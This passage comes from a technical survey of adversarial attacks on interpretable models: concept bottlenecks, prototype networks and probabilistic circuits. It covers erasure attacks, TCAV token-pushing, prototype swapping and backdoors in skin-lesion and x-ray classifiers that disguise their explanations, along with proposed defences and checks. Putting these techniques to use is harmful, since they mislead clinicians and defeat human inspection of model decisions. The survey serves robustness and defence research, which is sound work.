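|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AWA2) | 0.0160 | 0.0221 | 0.0441 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.0036 | 0.0054 | 0.0107 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 0.0109 | 0.0145 | 0.0374 |

Across the three models and datasets, the constrained attack added 14% to 44% as much error as the unconstrained one. Increasing it from five steps to ten added almost no further error. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, which is plausible because these models choose the class directly by similarity of attributes. However, the average change across 85 to 312 attributes can stay low even if one important attribute changes completely, and the attack in the knee example needs to change only one.

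### What happens when a clinician corrects a false concept

A clinician can catch a falsely reported bone spur by comparing the reported concepts with the x-ray. The clinician can then overwrite the value and let the head recompute the grade. But the attack may also have shifted other concepts to keep the grade from changing, and those shifts remain after the correction. The example below uses the same three-concept head with a different image.

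| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Attacked image | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Attacked image, concept 2 set to 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

The attack introduces concept 2 and lowers the value of concept 1, but not enough for it to count as absent. The clinician correctly sets concept 2 to 0, and the decision becomes wrong. The same correction on the original image would have left the decision right, with a margin of 0.20. The clinician could restore the right decision here by setting all three concepts to their true values, 1, 0 and 0. Sinha and colleagues did not test corrections on attacked images, so it is unknown how often this happens in trained models.

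### Robust Concept Learning

RCL is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. The attack it runs during training tries to make g's concept predictions as wrong as possible, and the training loss has three terms:

γ·(class error) + λ·(concept error) + α·(concept error on the altered image).

The training attack doesn't have to keep the class fixed, so it searches a wider set of image changes than erasure, introduction and confounding do. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from this formula, because the pseudocode's last term is the class error on the altered image. Anyone reproducing the defence would have to find out which version produced the results.

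Combined with hybrid training, RCL cut the success rate of erasure from 59% to 23% on CUB and from 54% to 1% on the knee data. When Sinha and colleagues raised the budget on CUB from 0.2 to 0.5, erasure succeeded against 36% of concepts with RCL and 99% without it. The results for introduction are less clear because the main table gives 23% for hybrid training with RCL on CUB, while the appendix gives 7% for the same test and only 12% and 14% at larger budgets. A larger budget should not make the attack less successful, so at least one of these figures is probably an error.

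RCL increased most of the errors on unaltered images. On CUB, adding RCL to hybrid training raised the class error from 21% to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%. With 112 concepts, this means about 20 wrong concepts per photograph instead of 12. The appendix nevertheless describes the errors with and without RCL as similar. On the knee data, the typical error in the grade rose from 0.40 to 0.45, while the error in the concepts fell from 0.58 to 0.53.

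Sinha and colleagues ran the same three attacks on the defended and undefended models, and did not test RCL against adaptive attacks. This omission matters less than it would for a defence that hides the gradient, because adversarial training has no separate component for an attacker to work around. But the knee results need a stronger test, because the success rate stays at 1% when the budget doubles from 10 to 20, and the mean concept change under the confounding attack is about 370 times smaller than without RCL. The model may have become very stable, or its gradients may have become too small or misleading for this attack to use. Attacks from several random starting points, and attacks that don't use gradients, could help distinguish these explanations.

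*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists two later responses to such attacks. One estimates a model's vulnerability from a reduction in uncertainty, and the other adds a "factor network" to limit what an attacker can do.

### The concepts stay and the decision changes

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) reversed the objective with an adversarial concept attack, which searches for an image that changes the class while every thresholded concept stays the same. The numerical example in the previous section showed that a linear head allows this, and the attack finds such images for trained networks.

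The attack modifies projected gradient descent (PGD) on the class error. It treats a concept as "sensitive" if its score, before conversion to a probability, is within 0.1 of the threshold (a probability between about 0.475 and 0.525). At every step, the attack finds the pixels whose next change would push a sensitive concept across the threshold and multiplies that change by a small negative number, such as −0.1. If any concept still crosses the threshold, the attempt counts as a failure.

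| Dataset | Adversarial concept attack | Plain PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The percentages are shares of the test images that the model originally classified correctly. ConceptShapes is a synthetic dataset in which each image shows two shapes. The pair of shapes determines the class, and the concepts describe properties such as size, colour and stripes. On this dataset, plain PGD succeeded almost as often as the new attack. Although plain PGD ignores the concepts, it left all of them unchanged for nearly a third of the images in the easier version.

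Opsahl and Antun set a very loose formal perturbation budget of 1, but the number and size of the attack steps impose a tighter limit on CUB. There, 300 steps of 0.000075 can change a pixel value by at most 0.0225. That is about six brightness levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, and fewer if the attack works on the rescaled values that the network receives. On ConceptShapes, 800 steps of 0.001 allow a change of 0.8, so the settings don't guarantee a small change. These results also don't show whether a concept layer makes the class harder to change than in a black-box model, and Zhang and colleagues report mixed evidence on that question.

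### What the attack shows about leakage

The attack shows that the decision depends on more than the list of present and absent concepts. Opsahl and Antun link this to concept leakage, but the attack can also succeed against a model whose soft values carry no extra information about the answer.

Other results in the paper provide better evidence of leakage. On CUB, about half of the test images had 15 or more wrongly predicted concepts, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 substantially reduced the ordinary CBM's accuracy, so the soft values had evidently helped it recognise species in ways that were lost in rounding. The poor concept predictions also make the 57.4% success rate less representative, since a better-trained model might resist the attack more often. On ConceptShapes, where the models learned the concepts properly, the attack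 still succeeded on more than a quarter of the images.

Accuracy alone may not reveal leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible predictor that sees the true concepts. This measure is always zero on CUB, because Opsahl and Antun's predictor reached 100% accuracy from the true concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids this ceiling by using only the few concepts whose true labels correlate least with the answer. It compares a classifier trained on the true values of those concepts with one trained on their predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain information that the concept names don't account for.

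### Architectures that pass information around the concepts

The new architectures in Opsahl and Antun's paper are meant to improve accuracy when training data are scarce. They are not a defence against the attack, and Opsahl and Antun did not attack them. CBM-Res and CBM-Skip give the output layer a second connection that bypasses the concepts. The Sequential Concept Model predicts the concepts at successive layers and passes them to the output layer together with the last hidden layer. Rounding the concepts barely changed the accuracy of these models, because the output layer still received the other information.

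The extra connection is a disadvantage for security. Thresholding the concepts rules out this attack in an ordinary CBM, but in a model with a bypass the class can change while every concept value stays the same. Some proposals against leakage have a similar problem. Sinha and Zhang describe a "side-channel" that predicts the answer from both the image and the concepts, so that the concepts no longer need to carry the extra information. This may make the concept values cleaner, but it also gives an attacker a way to change the decision without changing any concept.

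Other designs try to separate the underlying factors of an image before assigning them to concepts, or restrict which concepts can affect which answers. Sinha and Zhang compare ten architectures on six properties, including resistance to leakage and robustness to perturbations, and find none that has all six. They credit only InstCEM with both leakage resistance and robustness. Their comparison is a summary of the literature, and they do not attack all ten models under a common budget.

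### What the clinician sees when the concepts still match

This second failure is harder for a clinician to catch than a false bone spur. The reported findings agree with the x-ray, so a clinician who checks each concept will find no error, and may even trust the wrong grade more because of the agreement.

A clinician would benefit more from entering the findings into the model than from only reading them. In the example from the previous section, a clinician who confirms the findings by setting them to 1, 1 and 0 restores the original decision. Software could also round the concepts automatically, recompute the decision, and raise an alarm if it differs from the model's own.

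Leakage limits the value of this safeguard. If a model relies on extra information in its soft values, rounding them will also change decisions on unattacked images, causing too many false alarms. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that human corrections to a leaky model may reduce its accuracy, because each correction removes the leaked information and keeps only what the concept name means. In models with a bypass, confirming the concepts may not undo the attack at all, since the altered image still reaches the output through the bypass.

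### Explanations that depend on a few example images

Some tools add concept explanations to an ordinary network after training. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a user supplies images that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't. A linear classifier separates the network's internal features for the two sets, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. For an image x, the tool computes

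S(x) = ∇s(a(x))·v,

where a(x) is the list of features in the chosen layer and s is the score of a class as a function of those features. A positive value means that more "stripedness" would raise the score. Averaging S(x) over many images gives the importance of the concept for the class.

The same example images determine v for every later explanation, so they are a single point of failure. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, exploited this with a token-pushing attack, in which the "tokens" are the images that show the concept. The attacker changes each image by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 to move its features towards the average for unrelated images or for another concept. The attack doesn't change the network or the images it classifies, so every decision stays the same.

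The experiments used 40 example images per concept. The attack made "scaly" appear much less important for recognising snakes, although the effect varied by species and layer. A targeted version made corgis and dumbbells appear important for recognising honeycombs. The attacker doesn't need the exact network, since changes computed on one architecture also reduced the apparent importance of stripes for zebras in two others, at all but one of the layers tested.

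Brown and Kvinge also attacked a second tool, which uses the same kind of examples to draw pictures of what a neuron responds to. They measured how much its pictures differed from two sets made with clean examples. The distances were 1.39 and 1.34 after the attack and 1.21 and 1.14 with random noise added to the examples, while two clean runs differed by only 0.26. The tool is therefore fragile even without an attacker, and the attack changes the pictures only a little more than random noise does.

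A clinician using such a tool could read that an irregular border does not influence a melanoma diagnosis, and would get the same false message for every patient. Checking an individual scan would not reveal the cause. A hospital could store a checksum of the example images and verify it before each use, but this helps only if the images were clean when the hospital collected them.

CBMs are less exposed to this attack because annotations on thousands of training images fix the meaning of each concept. Baniecki and Biecek similarly argue that stricter training protects CBMs from the manipulation that works on prototype networks. This training protects the meaning of each concept, but an attacker can still alter the input image.

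## Attacks on networks that compare an image with stored examples

Prototype networks, which have no concept labels, explain a decision by showing parts of the image next to stored patches from training photographs. The user judges whether the two look alike. The network measures similarity differently than a person does, and attackers can exploit this.

### From patches to a decision

ProtoPNet scores a photograph by comparing each stored prototype with the photograph's grid of feature vectors. It converts the smallest distance d for each prototype into the similarity score log((d² + 1)/(d² + a)), then adds the weighted scores for each species. The example below has two species with two prototypes each, and a = 0.0001. It uses the weights that *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) gives for ProtoPNet,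 which are 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the others.

| Prototype | Original d² | Original similarity | Altered d² | Altered similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, head | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Species A, wing | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Species B, head | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Species B, wing | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Total for A | | 3.88 | | 0.96 |
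| Total for B | | −0.51 | | 2.41 |

The attacker has moved the feature vector of the bird's head away from one stored head and towards another. This reverses the decision, even though the wing still matches species A better.

The feature vectors leave out most of the detail in the pixels. One grid cell of a 224-by-224 colour photograph covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 brightness values. The networks trained in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) describe each cell with 128 or 256 numbers, so many different patches must have almost the same description. Training moves patches of the same species closer to that species' prototypes and further from the others, but it doesn't measure whether a person would find two patches alike. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the explanations are interpretable only if two patches are similar for the network exactly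 when they look similar to a person. Their experiments show that the network can treat patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

### Changing the explanation but not the class

The first attacks of this kind used handwritten digits. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested the self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola and an early prototype network called PrototypeDL. The self-explaining network's stability condition limits how much its relevances can change for a given change in the concept values, but it does not limit how much the concept values can change with the image.

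Zheng and colleagues therefore attacked the concept values. They altered an image of a 9 until its concept values resembled those of a 2, while the predicted class remained 9. Across the test set, an attacked image's concept values were typically closer to those of an image of another digit than an unaltered image's concept values were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit. The stability condition worked as designed, since the relevances hardly changed, but it did not protect the explanation.

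PrototypeDL stores whole digits instead of patches and computes the class from the distances to all of them. Its weights are fixed after training, so it satisfies the stability condition automatically. Zheng and colleagues report five examples in detail, from a network with 15 prototypes. In each, the attack tried to move the image away from the prototypes of its own digit without changing the class.

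| Digit in the image | Nearest prototype before | Nearest prototype after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a 2, at distance 0.23 | a 0, at distance 0.94 |
| 3 | a 3, at 0.28 | a 2, at 0.58 |
| 8 | an 8, at 0.47 | a 0, at 0.76 |
| 5 | a 5, at 0.14 | a 0, at 0.51 |
| 7 | a 7, at 0.35 | a 7, at 0.95 |

In four of the five cases, the explanation after the attack amounts to something like "this is a 2 because it looks like a 0". The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or 30% of the brightness range, which is a large change for a photograph. Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies: adversarial training for the stage that computes the concepts, and a limit on how fast the concepts can change with the input. Robust Concept Learning, the defence that Sinha and colleagues later tested on concept bottleneck models (CBMs), takes the first approach.

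Hoffmann and colleagues obtained similar results on the CUB bird photographs with a much smaller budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. They took a correctly classified photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a stored head with the bird's head. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter the photograph, raising the stored head's similarity to the bird's stomach and lowering its similarity to the bird's head. In their examples, the altered photographs looked unchanged and kept their correct class, but ProtoPNet now matched the stored head with the stomach, often with a very high similarity score.

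They also measured how often the attack succeeds, with and without adversarial training. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move each of the five most similar prototypes to a wrong place, and counted the attack as a success if at least one moved there.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Adversarial accuracy | Success in moving a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
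| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The adversarial accuracy comes from a separate attack on the class with the same budget. It fell to zero after standard training, so the comparison with stored patches gave no useful protection against an ordinary white-box attack. Adversarial training helped with both problems but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 20 percentage points. Hoffmann and colleagues trained for only ten epochs against a fast one-step attack, so more thorough training might achieve a better trade-off.

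### Evidence that the highlighted patch does not show

In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when training data come from several sources. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs of the same species were also compressed, but fell to between 45% and 50% on the original test photographs.

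The networks had evidently learned to recognise the compression, which narrows the choice to half the species. This was not visible in the explanations, which showed heads and wings as usual. Compressing random training images from every species largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then 76% to 78% on the original photographs and 75% to 77% on the partly compressed set. A hospital could face a similar problem if most of its cancer images came from one scanner.

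The box that ProtoPNet draws around a prototype's best match is also incomplete, because each grid vector in a deep network also depends on pixels outside its own cell. If the box contained all the evidence, altering pixels outside it would change neither its position nor the similarity score. Sacha and colleagues used PGD to lower the best-matching prototype's score by altering only the pixels outside the box, then measured how far the box moved and how much the score fell.

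Sacha and colleagues also tested a two-part remedy. The first part adds a training term that penalises changes in the network's similarity map when everything outside the box is masked. The second hides or distorts random rectangles in the training images. The table compares standard training with the best version of the remedy for each of four prototype networks, all using a ResNet-34 on CUB. Box movement is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes.

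| Network | Training | Box movement | Similarity lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| | Remedy | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | Standard | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| | Remedy | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Standard | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| | Remedy | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
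| ProtoTree | Standard | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| | Remedy | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

With standard training, changes outside the area that supposedly explained ProtoPNet's top similarity score lowered that score by almost a quarter. TesNet's score fell much less. Sacha and colleagues suspect this is because TesNet uses a different similarity function, since removing its special training terms made little difference. The remedy worked well on ProtoPNet but barely helped ProtoPool. It did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the extra training term increased training time by about 40%.

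This response to earlier criticism of prototype networks comes from a team that includes four designers of the prototype network ProtoPShare, all of whom also worked on ProtoPool. But the remedy solves a narrower problem than adversarial robustness. The attack lowers one similarity score and doesn't try to change the predicted class, so the accuracies in the last column are not comparable with the accuracies of zero that Hoffmann and colleagues found. It also doesn't change the pixels inside the box. The allowed change of 0.4 is large enough to be visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is acceptable in a test of what the network depends on, but it doesn't show what an unnoticed attack could achieve.

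### Prototypes in text classifiers

Results for text are more favourable to prototypes. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) added a prototype layer to three language models and compared them with the same models without it. The models classified news articles, encyclopaedia entries and film reviews. Five standard attacks replaced words with near-synonyms or introduced misspellings, using only the model's outputs to choose the changes.

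Attacks succeeded less often against the prototype versions in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. On film reviews, for example, the TextFooler attack succeeded on 99.9% of texts against plain BERT and 79.8% against BERT with prototypes. On encyclopaedia entries, the rates were 61.3% and 41.0%.

These figures overstate the benefit, because Sourati and colleagues chose the prototype settings that resisted the attacks best, from up to 270 combinations per language model. The benefit was less consistent when averaged over all settings, though attacks aimed directly at the model still tended to succeed less often against the prototype versions. In a second test, which reused texts that had fooled other models, the best prototype versions were more accurate than the plain models in 93.7% of conditions, but the average over all settings was more accurate in only 31.2%. Plain models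 trained on adversarial texts did better than the prototype versions in 71.2% of conditions.

All the attackers in the text experiments were also weaker than the white-box attacker in the bird experiments, who knew the network's weights. The text results therefore show that a well-chosen prototype layer can make some practical attacks harder, but they don't contradict the zero adversarial accuracy on birds.

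In one example, the original text described Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century saint from North Wales. The attack changed one occurrence of "saint" to "street", and the model classified the entry as a place instead of a person. The two most influential prototypes also changed, from prototypes near descriptions of people to prototypes near descriptions of places, so a user could see from the explanation what had gone wrong.

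### Bird species explained by car parts

The attacks described so far alter the input to a finished model. Baniecki and Biecek consider an attacker who supplies the model or influences its training, for example by publishing a modified network for others to download. Their first experiment, prototype manipulation, changes the stored examples.

ProtoPNet and several of its successors learn each prototype as a list of numbers that at first corresponds to no particular image. A later training stage, called projection, replaces each list with the feature vector of the closest patch in the training photographs, so the model can display that patch as the stored example. Baniecki and Biecek projected the prototypes of a bird classifier onto photographs of cars, then readjusted the weights of the last layer.

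The experiments used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. It compares groups of up to four image patches with stored examples and adds the similarities, each at most 1, so its highest score is 4. The experiments also included photographs of 13 kinds of bird that are not in the CUB dataset. The table gives average accuracy on the CUB test photographs over five runs.

| Network inside ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
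|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% is consistent with the CaiT version, although its illustrations come from the DeiT-Small version. With CaiT, car parts worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds, and accuracy was practically the same as the 85.8% that ProtoViT's designers had reported for an unmodified model. Accuracy was lower, between 68.6% and 77.1%, when the developers used car photographs for projection during ordinary training.

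The resulting explanations match parts of birds to parts of cars. The model recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched black wings to black car doors, and the blue parts of a lazuli bunting to blue car parts. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" and that people accept ordinary bird prototypes partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports an expectation.

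The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. The model has about 2,000 prototypes. Once the last layer has adapted to them, that many similarity scores probably carry enough information to identify a bird, whatever the stored patches depict. The conclusion that prototypes are uninterpretable is less certain. Many of the matches share a colour or a shape, so users can still learn something from the patches about what the network responds to. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the bird prototypes help people predict or correct the original model's decisions.

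Anyone who looked at the explanations would notice the car version of the attack, but replacing the prototypes with patches from other birds would be much harder to notice. A buyer with access to the approved training photographs could detect either version by checking that every stored vector comes from a patch in one of them, provided that nobody has changed the neural component since projection. This check would not show that the network's similarity scores agree with human judgments. Prototype networks without a projection stage, such as PIP-Net, are not vulnerable to this manipulation.

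### Backdoors in medical image classifiers

Baniecki and Biecek attacked PIP-Net with backdoors. PIP-Net gives each prototype a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it is present, and adds these values using non-negative weights. They trained the network to separate benign from malignant skin lesions and normal from abnormal bone x-rays. For the skin task, they simplified the labels by counting common moles as benign and the other eight classes, including "unknown", as malignant.

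The trigger was one of four small patterns in a randomly chosen corner of the image. A user might discover an ordinary backdoor, because the explanation would probably highlight the corner. The two attacks avoid this by controlling the explanation as well as the class:

- A disguising attack trains the model to keep the explanation of the triggered image close to the original one, although the class changes.
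- A red herring attack removes this restriction, so the explanation can change completely and highlight other parts of the image as evidence for the wrong class.

In the table, the success rate is the share of triggered images whose predicted class changed. The last two columns show how much the explanations differ from those of the original model. Higher values mean a greater difference, but the scale has no fixed unit and varies between networks. All values are averages over three runs.

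| Attack | Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Difference, no trigger | Difference, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | Skin | ResNet-18 | 86.3% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 5.40 | 6.18 |
| | | ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% | 87.5% | 91.0% | 6.55 | 7.81 |
| | Bone | ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 1.47 | 1.77 |
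| | | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 5.53 | 8.94 |
| | | ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 3.17 | 4.22 |
| Red herring | Skin | ResNet-18 | 86.3% | 85.8% | 89.1% | 18.5 | 108 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 12.1 | 127 |
| | | ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 11.0 | 430 |
| | Bone | ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 19.0 | 85.2 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 9.63 | 88.5 |
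| | | ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 4.83 | 427 |

The attacks on ConvNeXt-T are the most worrying. The red herring attack changed the class of more than 95% of the triggered images but reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal it. The attacks on the ResNets were easier to notice because they reduced accuracy more. The paper reports a loss of up to 5 points, but its tables include a loss of 6.4 points on bone x-rays.

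The trigger increased the difference in explanations by an average factor of only 1.3 in the disguising attack. For the red herring attack, Baniecki and Biecek report an average factor of 26, with a range from about 4.5 for ResNet-18 to 88 for ConvNeXt-T, both on bone x-rays.

These measurements don't establish how often a clinician would be deceived. Even when the numerical difference is small, the model might still draw a box around the trigger, and the paper judges this from selected examples, not from a study with users. Some attempts failed visibly because the model highlighted a trigger in a particular corner or with a particular pattern. The paper also doesn't report how many predicted classes change when the same patterns appear on images given to an unmodified model, so part of the success rate may come from ordinary sensitivity to the patterns.

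Inspecting the stored prototypes does not expose the backdoor either, because PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with the closest patches from a set of reference images, none of which contains the trigger. PIP-Net was also designed to abstain when an image is unlike its training data, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this behaviour. Their skin and bone models treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. A hospital could probably catch these triggers by covering the corners of its test images and checking whether the model's decisions change. This check would miss triggers that affect the whole image, such as the slight rotations or changes of colour temperature that Baniecki and Biecek propose for future study.

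### The comparison with concept labels, and proposed remedies

Baniecki and Biecek expect CBMs to resist both kinds of manipulation better. A CBM has no projection stage where an attacker could swap the stored examples. If a backdoor changed the reported concepts, a user could check a named finding such as "irregular border" against the image more easily than an unnamed heatmap. A limited list of concepts also leaves less room for shortcuts, or at least means that the remaining shortcuts have names.

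They did not test this expectation on a CBM. Attackers can also plant backdoors through concept labels, as in the CAT attacks of Lai and colleagues. A CBM can reach a wrong decision while all its thresholded concepts remain correct, so comparing the concepts with the image would not reveal every attack.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend training prototype networks on ImageNet, the large photograph collection that most robustness tests for ordinary networks use. Researchers could then compare both kinds of network on the same benchmarks. They also suggest ProtoPDebug, a tool that lets people correct a model's prototypes, as a possible defence. People might use it to remove a prototype that depends on a visible artefact, but when a backdoor is disguised, they see no suspicious prototype to reject.

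Baniecki and Biecek point to LucidPPN (2025) as a newer design with better interpretability. It aligns prototypes with parts of the object and separates colour from other visual features, so a user could see whether a match depends on the colour blue or on the shape of a wing. The car experiment left unclear whether matches depended on colour or shape. Baniecki and Biecek do not report testing LucidPPN against their own attacks.

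## When a logical or probabilistic reasoner sits on top of a neural network

Some interpretable models replace the linear head with a reasoner, which applies explicit rules or probabilities to the network's estimates. An attacker can still make the network produce wrong estimates for an image, but the reasoner may limit the error's effect on the decision, or even correct the error.

### How a neural probabilistic circuit reaches a decision

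A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) has two parts, which its developers train separately. The concept predictor g gives a probability for each value that an attribute such as colour or shape can take. A probabilistic circuit, which is a graph of sums and products, represents how attributes and classes occur together in the training data. For any combination of attribute values, it can compute the probability of each class. The prediction for an image x is the weighted sum

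P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x)·P(y | a),

where a runs over all combinations of attribute values. The weight P(a | x) is the product of the network's probabilities for the individual values, which assumes that the attributes are independent once the image is known.

In the example below, the network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "circle" 0.8. An attack then lowers "red" to 0.5.

| Combination | Weight before | Weight after | Probability of "no entry" from the circuit |
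|---|---|---|---|
| Red, circle | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Red, triangle | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blue, circle | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Blue, triangle | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sum | 0.719 | 0.475 | |

A reader can see that most of the lost probability moved from red circles to blue circles, which the circuit rarely associates with "no entry".

### Why the circuit cannot amplify a change

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) measures the effect of an attack by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the example, the four weights change by 0.32, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.08, so the distance is 0.40. The distance between the two class predictions is 0.719 − 0.475 = 0.244.

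Their Theorem 3.4 shows that the change in the class probabilities is at most the change in the probabilities of the attribute combinations, which is at most the sum of the changes for the individual attributes. Each change is the worst case within the perturbation budget, averaged over images.

The proof of the first inequality takes four steps.

1. The attack changes the weight of each combination a by some amount Δ(a), but it does not change the circuit's P(y | a). The probability of class y therefore changes by Σₐ Δ(a)·P(y | a).
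2. Gains and losses can cancel, so the size of this change is at most Σₐ |Δ(a)|·P(y | a).
3. For each combination, the class probabilities add up to 1. Summing over all classes therefore gives a total change of at most Σₐ |Δ(a)|.
4. Halving both totals turns them into total variation distances.

The second inequality follows from replacing the attributes' original probabilities with the attacked ones, one attribute at a time. Each replacement moves the distribution over combinations by exactly that attribute's distance, and the overall distance is at most the sum of these distances.

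The argument applies to any fixed table of class probabilities, whether or not a circuit computes it. It is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

The theorem establishes that the circuit cannot make the change larger. Chen and Zhao draw a stronger conclusion. They write that the robustness of an NPC "depends solely on that of the attribute recognition model" and that adding a circuit does not affect it. The theorem does not show this, because only its upper limit is the same for every circuit. The actual change can be anywhere between zero and that limit, depending on the circuit. A circuit that returns the same class probabilities for every combination is useless but perfectly robust, because its output never changes. A circuit that assigns each combination to its own class passes on the whole change. The circuit in the example passes on 0.244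 of a possible 0.40.

A linear head has no such guarantee because its weights can be arbitrarily large, as the earlier margin formula implies. Suppose a head computes the score 20c − 10 from one concept value c and applies the logistic function to get a probability. If an attack lowers c from 0.55 to 0.45, the score falls from 1 to −1 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. The same attack would change the class probabilities of an NPC with a single yes-or-no attribute by at most 0.10. Chen and Zhao cite Sinha and colleagues as evidence that linear heads reduce robustness, but the main attacks in that study kept the predicted class fixed.

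The guarantee limits how much the probabilities change, but the NPC's decision can still flip. If the circuit just copies the attribute, a fall in the attribute's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the decision. In the traffic-sign example, the probability of "no entry" drops below 0.5 even though the circuit reduces the change by more than a third. The decision is guaranteed not to flip only if the most probable class leads the next one by more than twice the total variation distance.

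### Correcting misread attributes

Robust Concept Learning, the adversarial training method of Sinha and colleagues, is meant to keep the concepts from changing. The robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC) of Chen and Zhao is designed to reach the right class even when some concepts change. It uses the same trained network and circuit as the NPC but combines their outputs differently.

The method resembles an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair a few wrong symbols. Here the valid codes are the attribute combinations that occur often enough in the training data. Each code belongs to its most probable class. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which codes from two different classes differ. The model can then tolerate up to

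r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. The neighbourhood of a class contains every combination that differs from one of its codes in at most r attributes. Because 2r is less than d, no combination belongs to the neighbourhoods of two classes.

For each class, RNPC sums the network's probabilities over the whole neighbourhood. It multiplies this total by the class probabilities that the circuit gives for the valid codes alone, adds the results and rescales them to sum to 1. A misread combination such as "blue, circle, slash" therefore counts as the valid code for a no-entry sign, "red, circle, slash".

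In a small example, three attributes each take the value 0, 1 or 2, and two classes have one valid code each, 000 and 222. The codes differ in all three attributes, so d = 3 and r = 1. The neighbourhood of 000 contains every combination with at least two zeros. The true code is 000, and an attack on the first attribute leaves the probabilities of reading 0 at 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95.

| Event | One attribute attacked | Two attributes attacked |
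|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of reading 0 | 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 |
| All three read 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Exactly two read 0 | 0.822 | 0.172 |
| Weight of class 000 | 0.912 | 0.181 |

An attack on one attribute could give the single combination 200 a weight of 0.812. An NPC would evaluate the circuit on this combination, which never occurs in the training data, so the output could be almost anything. RNPC instead counts the combination towards 000.

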